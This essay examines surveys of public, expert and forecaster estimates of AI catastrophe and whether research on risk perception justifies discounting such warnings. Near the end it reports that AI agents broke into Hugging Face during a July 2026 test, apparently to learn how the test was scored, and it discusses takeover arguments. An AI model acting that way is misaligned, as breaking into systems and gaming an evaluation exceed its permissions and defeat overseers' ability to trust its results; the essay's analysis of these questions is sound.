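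In a University of Zurich study, some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The resulting paper, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reports that the catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms. All groups worried more about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about a threat to humanity.

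This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not reduce people's other concerns. It does not show what years of such coverage would do, or that participants thought a catastrophe unlikely or unimportant. Someone who considers job losses almost certain and extinction a 5 percent risk could reasonably say that jobs worry her more.

Other surveys also find that people worry mainly about everyday life. When Pew asked Americans to describe AI's biggest risks in their own words, the most common theme was the erosion of human abilities and relationships. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 Americans about eight possible harms. Average concern was 4.45 out of 7, and faked election content worried people most.

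AI also ranks low among the problems the public considers important. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

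Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation of AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. They suggest that messages about extinction ranked low because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to imagine an unprecedented event, but the message test did not check these explanations. Coleman's American respondents also ranked extinction low.

All these public surveys predate the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the resignations and warnings that followed, so they cannot show whether those events made AI a higher priority.

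### Where specialists are more optimistic

Pew asked more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts many of the same questions. The experts were far more hopeful about AI's effects on ordinary life.

| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
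| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Highly concerned that AI will cause job losses | 25% | 56% |

Despite this difference, the public and the experts could both be right about their own prospects, since an AI engineer may well gain from a technology that puts a clerk out of work. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with 63 percent of the men but only 36 percent of the women expecting a positive future.

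People who know more about AI can be less concerned about it or more concerned, depending on what they know. Palm and colleagues cite German research in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a different pattern among AI specialists, some of whom knew little about AI safety research. Scalable oversight, for example, is the problem of supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check. Of the specialists familiar with the term, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it.

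Those who knew more about safety concepts were also somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Learning the arguments may have persuaded them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to study the subject.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Specialists have sometimes been at least as worried about extinction as the public. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that the 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term political predictions. Participants could debate each other before giving their final answers.

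In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives higher medians for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, 12 percent for the experts and 2 percent for the superforecasters. In a separate survey of 912 college graduates, the median for extinction by AI was 2 percent, between the extinction estimates of the two tournament groups.

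Hilliard and two colleagues (2024) cite the 3 percent and 0.38 percent figures as evidence that the threat of an AI takeover is low. They attribute much of the public's fear to poor education about AI. But the graduates gave a lower figure than the experts, so if poor education explains why the graduates were more worried than the superforecasters, it must also explain the experts' answers. And 3 percent is not obviously low, since a 3 percent chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of 240 million.

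The superforecasters' good records give their estimates some weight, but they earned those records on questions that had answers within a few years. Reliable expertise requires feedback, among other things, and neither group had feedback on predictions about AI and extinction.

In late spring 2026 the institute asked another such question, about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. A Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek called the institute's surveys the best attempt at such forecasts its writer knew of. The article's answer to whether AI will kill everyone was "probably not", but it described the odds as worryingly high.

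### What AI researchers say

The group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

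In September 2026, AI Impacts published its next survey, which researchers had answered in December 2024. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which they analyzed 1,580. The median estimated probability of extinction or similar disempowerment had doubled to 10 percent, but the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent.

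The doubling of the median makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. People often answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median a long way. Suppose 48 of 100 researchers say 10 percent and the other 52 say 5 percent. The median is 5 percent. If three of the 52 switch to 10 percent, the median becomes 10 percent, although 97 researchers have not changed their answers. In the December 2024 survey, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. In 2023 the share was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

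Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. The organizers also think the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the venues it sampled. This could bias the results in either direction.

People who chose to attend an event on the subject gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when attendees at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey, their median was already in the 40 to 60 percent band before the event. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, but the wording was also slightly different, attendees chose from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey.

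The table shows how much the questions differ, as well as the answers.

| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| College graduates | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
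| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 10% |
| Harvard event audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No deadline | 40–60% |

Researchers who give extinction a substantial probability may still think about other problems first. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a project that sorted thousands of researchers' written answers by hand. Extinction was not their main concern, and most of their worries were more varied and immediate. People answer an open question with what comes to mind, but when asked about extinction they give an estimate even if they rarely think about it.

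Views on policy are also separate from estimates of risk. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view because she thinks catastrophe is likely, or because she thinks even a small chance of it justifies delay.

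### Forecasts of when, not whether

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are separate from estimates of how dangerous it will be. Someone may expect it within ten years and still think it will be safe.

AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047, and in the next survey, by 2042. But in the later survey, they gave a 50 percent chance of it being possible to automate every occupation by 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. The gap was even larger in 2023, at 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 2023 gap as a framing effect and warns that such surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field.

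The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, which began reporting in 2025, mostly answers questions about the pace and effects of AI progress. Its median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". This prediction is about AI's importance and is compatible with either a good or a bad outcome.

One of the panel's results is also easy to misread. The institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that reality most resembled a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23 percent. After a critic objected that the report presented this as the probability of rapid progress, the institute changed the wording to match the question.

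### Percentages, odds and words

The format of an answer can matter far more than its wording. In the survey of 912 college graduates, the median chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute then gave respondents from the same sample examples of known low-probability events and asked them to answer again in odds. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

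Asking for percentages may raise people's estimates. Many people think of percentages as whole numbers from 1 to 99, so someone who considers extinction extremely unlikely may say 1 percent, which is 150,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million. The examples of rare events may lower estimates by suggesting that extinction is similarly rare. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

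The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. Odds of 1 in 15 million by 2100 average roughly 1 in a billion a year for nuclear war, disease, asteroids and AI combined, and few people could justify such confidence. The experiment mainly shows that most respondents had no settled estimate.

Specialists may be less affected. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but had probably influenced tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, so at least half of them were willing to give a number below 1 percent. But nobody can be sure how the experts would have answered in odds without asking them.

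In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its 2023 results by noting that four versions of the extinction question produced similar medians, three of 5 percent and one of 10 percent. This is a fair reply to critics who blame one particular wording, but all four versions asked for a probability, so their agreement does not rule out that this format affected the answers.

Survey answers given in words are also hard to compare with numerical estimates. In the YouGov poll, 53 percent of Americans said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, whereas the median college graduate had put extinction by AI at 2 percent. The groups and dates differ, and opinion may have changed. But "somewhat likely" also has no fixed meaning, and a person who wants to express concern about AI may choose it without believing the chance is close to 50 percent.

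People can give the same number and mean different things. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that 10 percent did not seem unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The AI researchers' median was also 10 percent, but the question they answered had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but no longer hold power, so a researcher could give that answer and still think Hubinger's estimate far too high.

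A third use of the figure includes much less severe outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if present practices continued. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a purely financial disaster would count. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower. Support theory also suggests that listing the dangers separately may have raised the estimates.

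A single survey figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the outcome, the deadline, the answer format and who chose to reply. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable. The tournament's experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same format, and the experts' median was about eight times as high. A different format might have changed both medians, but the format alone would not explain why the two groups disagreed.

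## Whether the research justifies discounting AI risk claims

Some writers use the psychology of risk to argue that warnings about AI exaggerate the danger. Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People inflate the risk of hazards that are new and dreaded.
2. People see AI as a new and dreaded hazard.
3. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe come from the same mental processes that inflate other risks.
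4. No bias of similar size pushes these estimates down.
5. We should therefore lower the estimates.

The best-known versions leave some of these steps unstated.

### Pinker, Thierer and Hanson

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to making the whole argument, in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He points out that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so when someone gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, the number expresses only how confident they feel. Pinker thinks availability tends to inflate such numbers, as does negativity bias, the tendency to give bad events and news more weight than good. He also thinks commentators have an incentive to be gloomy, because people who spread fear seem serious and those who stay calm seem naive.

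One of Pinker's examples is the millennium bug. Organizations worldwide spent about $100 billion preparing their software for the year 2000, but many countries and small businesses that had done nothing also had no problems. This comparison is good evidence that the alarm was excessive, though some of the unprepared may have benefited from repairs software makers had already made. Pinker does not conclude that every warning of catastrophe is false.

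The policy analyst Adam Thierer made a similar case about the internet in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He argues that people judge risk poorly and that this helps to produce "technopanics", intense public, political and academic reactions to new technologies. When AOL and Time Warner announced their merger in 2000, for example, one columnist warned of "new totalitarianisms", but three years later the merged company had lost $99 billion. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term to claims that AI could cause human extinction. It lists signs of panic, such as quasi-religious language and references to *The Terminator*, but acknowledges that calling a reaction a technopanic does not make the technology harmless.

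The economist Robin Hanson puts more emphasis on fear of change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he writes that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail. He says they usually protect themselves by dismissing it as science fiction, but that this became harder once they had used ChatGPT. He compares AI to nuclear energy, which he says the public rejected fifty years ago after seeing its future unusually vividly. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he likens the fear of AI to people's long-standing suspicion of groups that seem different from them.

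Hanson's argument is only partly about probabilities. He expects our human descendants to have very different values from ours too, and asks why machines with different values should alarm us so much more. Joe Carlsmith's reply, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, separates Hanson's claim that AIs will be more like us than people fear from his claim that future humans will be less like us than people assume. Neither claim depends on how people judge risks. Someone who accepted both might still prefer human descendants, and that preference is a matter of values.

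### Whether people inflate new and dreaded hazards

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, gave Broad and Metz a simple version of the first premise in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he said, citing people who think flying is more dangerous than driving.

Nuclear power provides some of the best evidence that people overestimate new and dreaded risks. Many people who dreaded it expected enormous losses in a disastrous year, though they gave low estimates of its deaths in an average year. In the 1978 study, newness was almost unrelated to risk ratings, and Pachur's reanalysis found little sign that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes.

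History also suggests that novelty alone does not cause alarm. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for popular predictions that technology would destroy civilization. It finds none in the Industrial Revolution and almost none after the 1860s, when trains, mass production and electric light were changing city life. The closest case was intellectuals' worry that coal would run out.

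Dread can be a response to real features of a hazard. Suppose two chemical plants each have a 1 percent chance a year of developing a dangerous fault. Operators at the first plant can stop nine out of ten faults before anyone is hurt, while operators at the second can't stop any. The second plant is ten times as likely to have an accident, so a neighbor who fears it more because nobody can control it is not mistaken. Catastrophic potential is also a reason for greater fear, because it means more deaths should be expected if something goes wrong.

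A defender of the discounting argument can reply that people may count these features twice. They might include the lack of control when they estimate the chance of an accident, then raise the estimate again because the lack of control frightens them. This is possible, but a researcher would need to compare their estimates with an independent estimate of the danger to show it.

### Whether people see AI this way

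Hammitt told Broad and Metz that AI "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control", and thought this explained the huge social concern about it. Surveys only partly support his explanation. Many Americans want more control over AI, but their concern has grown as AI has become more familiar, and none of the surveys described so far placed AI on Slovic's map.

A defender could answer that people may regard a chatbot as an ordinary tool and still see an AI takeover as new and dreadful. That seems plausible, and limiting the premise to one kind of outcome makes it easier to believe. But the surveys did not test whether people hold both views.

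### Where the estimates come from

The premise that estimates of AI catastrophe come from the same mental processes has better support, at least for the general public. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to consult. Changing the format and examples enormously lowered college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson similarly says that rewording the question changes specialists' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and that people are consistently overconfident about abstract, distant things.

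But unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high. Pinker says that the stated probability of a catastrophe only measures someone's confidence. If so, that applies to an estimate of one in a million as much as to an estimate of one in ten. And if nobody can tell whether the right figure is 0.01 or 0.00001, there is no basis for saying that 0.01 is too high.

Pinker could answer that psychologists have found which way these biases push in other areas. However, the direction of availability bias depends on whether people think of films about AI catastrophes or look for real examples, of which there are none.

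*Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), a psychologist's article in Quillette, offers an evolutionary explanation for Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI. Strangers were often dangerous to our ancestors, so natural selection favored those who became wary when they saw unfamiliar footprints. On this account, the same wariness makes people imagine that aliens and ghosts mean them harm, and now makes them fear AI. The article gives no evidence, however, that Hawking or Musk formed their views this way.

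Many people who worry about AI would deny that dread or novelty explains their worry. A commenter on Hanson's post wrote that he and his friends generally welcome new technology, and that they fear superhuman AI because they have analyzed its dangers. People can be wrong about their own reasons, so his account is not conclusive. Still, none of the studies described so far traced a specialist's estimate to dread.

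### The mirror argument

Other writers use the same kind of research to argue that people underestimate the risk from AI. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, the investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026) imagines a new form of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy but have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years. He thinks most of us would reject it, yet AI development continues although some specialists put its dangers that high. He thinks the affect heuristic explains the difference, because AI arouses too little feeling for people to respond to such a number. Wiggins deliberately leaves open whether the specialists' estimates are reasonable.

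Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, made a more detailed case in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. He was writing mainly about developers who might fail to notice that their system was dangerous. Because many findings in psychology had failed to replicate, he chose biases that he considered well established:

- **Illusion of control.** People expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. Critch cites a review of 53 experiments.
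- **Mere exposure.** People come to like things they encounter often, according to a review of 208 experiments, so developers may come to trust a system they work with every day.
- **Escalation of commitment.** Groups that have invested in a failing plan tend to invest more, and software teams seem especially prone to this.
- **Optimism bias.** People think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, divorce or have a car accident.

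Roy-Stang and Davies add evidence from an experiment in which people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10 percent were red, or on drawing seven reds in a row from a bag in which 90 percent were red. The first bet wins 52 percent of the time and the second 48 percent, but people consistently preferred the second. If there are many unlikely ways to lose control of AI, people may therefore underestimate the chance that at least one will happen.

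The mirror argument also falls short of the standard that the discounting argument has to meet. It assumes that findings about marbles, cancer and software projects apply to estimates of an AI catastrophe. Roy-Stang and Davies note that researchers have identified more than 200 biases, and they selected theirs partly for their apparent relevance to AI. With so many to choose from, a writer could assemble a long list to support either side. Roy-Stang and Davies propose experiments to test whether the biases affect judgments about AI as predicted.

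Some of the biases also apply poorly to claims about AI risk. Optimism bias is the belief that one is safer than other people, but human extinction would affect everyone. The bias might still lead a company to consider its own system safer than a competitor's, which is one of the ways Critch applies it. Escalation of commitment concerns what people do, and a team could continue a project it knew to be dangerous. Underinsurance likewise shows that people fail to protect themselves, but not that they think disasters are unlikely.

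The mirror argument therefore gives no good reason to raise anyone's estimate. But it weakens the discounting argument, which depends on the assumption that no bias of similar size pushes estimates down. Nobody has measured the opposing biases in judgments about AI, so nobody knows which is larger. The balance may also differ from person to person. A developer who has worked on a system for years and an activist who reads about disasters every day probably formed their views under different influences.

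### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Some critics begin by assuming that the warnings are wrong. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, says of people who call AI an existential threat, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". It then looks for reasons why they make the claim. Its examples of misplaced fears include a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. The essay puts COVID-19's death toll at 7 million. The prediction was too high, but it is a poor example of a misplaced fear because a deadly pandemic began soon afterward.

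The campaign group PauseAI makes the opposite assumption. Its article *The difficult psychology of existential risk* attributes disbelief partly to normalcy bias, the tendency to expect life to continue as usual even in an emergency. It mentions survivors of the September 11 attacks, who waited an average of six minutes before leaving the towers. It also suggests that people dismiss the warnings as a conspiracy or a cult because such explanations are comforting, whereas "the correct explanation is that AI is in fact dangerous". But the survivors' delay shows only that people can react slowly to a disaster around them. Someone who doubts a forecast may have found the arguments for it weak.

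Thierer's term "threat inflation" has a similar difficulty. He takes it from two political scientists, who define it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". A critic must already have that analysis to apply the term.

Pointing to people's motives doesn't refute their claims about AI risk either. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes several reasons people might exaggerate. A company may want regulations that burden its competitors, and a scientist who has won attention with a mild warning may make stronger ones and then feel bound to stand by them. But Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and he thinks arguments about the substance matter most. Pinker likewise accepts that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real.

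The origin of a belief matters if the same cause would have produced the belief even if it were false. Suppose a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast. Anyone who knows this can reasonably pay less attention to the alarm, but the false alarms don't show that the house cannot burn down.

### How much alarm counts as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose that 2 percent of new technologies are seriously dangerous, that the public becomes alarmed about 90 percent of the dangerous ones, and that it also becomes alarmed about 60 percent of the harmless ones. These figures are hypothetical, but they describe a public with a strong bias toward alarm. Of 1,000 technologies, we would expect:

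| | Public alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 588 | 392 | 980 |
| Total | 606 | 394 | 1,000 |

The public is alarmed about 606 technologies, of which 18 are dangerous. For someone who knows only that a technology has caused alarm, the probability that it is dangerous is therefore:

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60) ≈ 0.03

Alarm has raised the probability of danger from 2 percent to about 3 percent, so it is weak evidence. If dangerous and harmless technologies caused alarm equally often, the probability would stay at 2 percent. It would fall below 2 percent only if harmless technologies caused alarm more often than dangerous ones, and the research on risk perception does not show that. With these figures, a lack of alarm would be more informative, since only 2 of the 394 technologies that caused no alarm, or about 0.5 percent,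 are dangerous.

Learning about bias can still justify a large reduction in some people's estimates. Suppose a man starts from the same 2 percent but believes that the public becomes alarmed about only 10 percent of harmless technologies. After seeing the alarm, he will put the chance of danger at about 16 percent. If he then learns that the public becomes alarmed about 60 percent of harmless technologies, he should lower his estimate to 3 percent. He has no reason to go below his original 2 percent, because it did not depend on anyone's alarm.

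It also matters whether people became alarmed independently. If five groups had each studied the technology separately, with the same error rates as the public, and all five were alarmed, the probability of danger would rise from 2 percent to about 13 percent. If four of them had copied the fifth, as in an informational cascade, the probability would rise to only 3 percent.

### Why no correction factor carries over

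Even if people did exaggerate the danger of AI, we would not know how much to reduce their estimates. The best-known measurements of such errors come from the 1978 study of causes of death. The table shows the results of calculating a correction from the average answers of the students who knew the number of road deaths and applying it to a 5 percent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

| Cause | True deaths a year | Students' estimate | Correction | A 5% estimate becomes |
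|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | Divide by 190 | 0.03% |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | Divide by 7.6 | 0.7% |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | Multiply by 2.2 | 11% |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | Multiply by 28 | 142% |

The last result is impossible, and the others differ by a factor of more than 400. Choosing the botulism figure because an AI catastrophe is also very unlikely would assume the answer to the question, since people overestimated botulism deaths largely because botulism is rare. The students were also estimating how many people die each year from a familiar cause, whereas a forecaster estimates the probability of a single event that has never happened.

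The size of a bias also depends on the conditions in which people answer. Roy-Stang and Davies cite a replication of the Linda experiment in which 58 percent of people made the conjunction error. The figure fell to 33 percent when people could earn a small reward for a correct answer, and to 17 percent when they could discuss the problem with two others. A correction based on students who answered alone might therefore be far too large for forecasters who have debated a question for weeks.

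Forecasters may also have already corrected for bias. Suppose a researcher first thinks the risk is 10 percent but reports 5 percent because she knows about availability bias. A reader who halves her estimate for the same reason gets 2.5 percent, which corrects for the same bias twice.

A better correction would come from the record of similar warnings. The Center for Data Innovation describes a cycle in which fears about a new technology peak and then fade, as people adopt it and many of the harms never appear. Palladium lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the catastrophes that people expected to end civilization. If a complete list showed that nearly all such warnings had been false, that would be a reason, independent of any theory about dread, to start from a low probability.

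This list would have to include warnings that people wrongly ignored as well as famous false alarms. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, for example, tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Predictions of human extinction would appear on the list only as failures, even if some of the past dangers had been considerable, because no one would be left to record a correct one. Palladium accepts that the reasoning behind each prediction deserves a separate evaluation.

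### Which claims the research affects

Findings about bias matter most when someone offers other people's fear as evidence. A poll in which half the public expects AI to destroy humanity is weak evidence of the danger, since most respondents have not studied the question and may have copied one another. Public calm about AI would also be poor evidence of safety if it came from years of company advertising.

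Vivid scenarios of an AI takeover also deserve suspicion because of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. But as with the laboratory virus story, showing that one scenario is improbable does not rule out the others.

Intuitive probabilities are harder to assess. Wording and format affect the answers people give, which is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, especially from people who have thought little about the subject. This supports considering a wider range of estimates, both above and below the stated figure. Someone who says "5 percent" on a hunch has given us little reason to prefer that to 1 percent or 15 percent.

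The research is much less relevant to technical arguments. Pinker's essay contains two that do not depend on psychology. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for dominance, because a designed AI need not have the drives that evolution gave humans. He also finds it implausible that engineers would be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it.

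These arguments are now central to the debate. In the subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that the dangers of AI are real but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026), a blogger who takes the risk seriously, reports that Pinker considers his main contribution to be reasonable arguments about why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander responded to those arguments. If intelligence and the desire for power are separate, that counts against some warnings even if the people who gave them felt no dread.

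The physicist Max Tegmark tries to avoid this objection in his version of the warning. In a passage that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote as an example of extreme rhetoric, he writes that a superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity because it was competent and had goals that conflicted with ours, not because it had turned evil. The language is dramatic, but the claim does not require an AI to want dominance. To answer it, a critic would have to show that developers can give AI systems the right goals, or can keep control of systems with the wrong ones.

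The psychology of risk affects measurements of how AI systems behave less than it affects other evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to find out how a test was scored, which supports the idea that a system can cause harm without hostility. The break-in happened during a test, so it also weakens Pinker's assurance that testing will keep people safe, but it does not show that such a system could kill everyone.

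People can still misread measurements. Roy-Stang and Davies warn that a few failures may look like proof that AI is uncontrollable, even if such failures are rare or developers have since corrected them. But other researchers can check for this by repeating the test. Suppose that dangerous systems fail a certain test 80 percent of the time and safe ones 8 percent of the time. A failure would then raise a 3 percent probability that a system is dangerous to about 24 percent, however much the person running the test feared AI.
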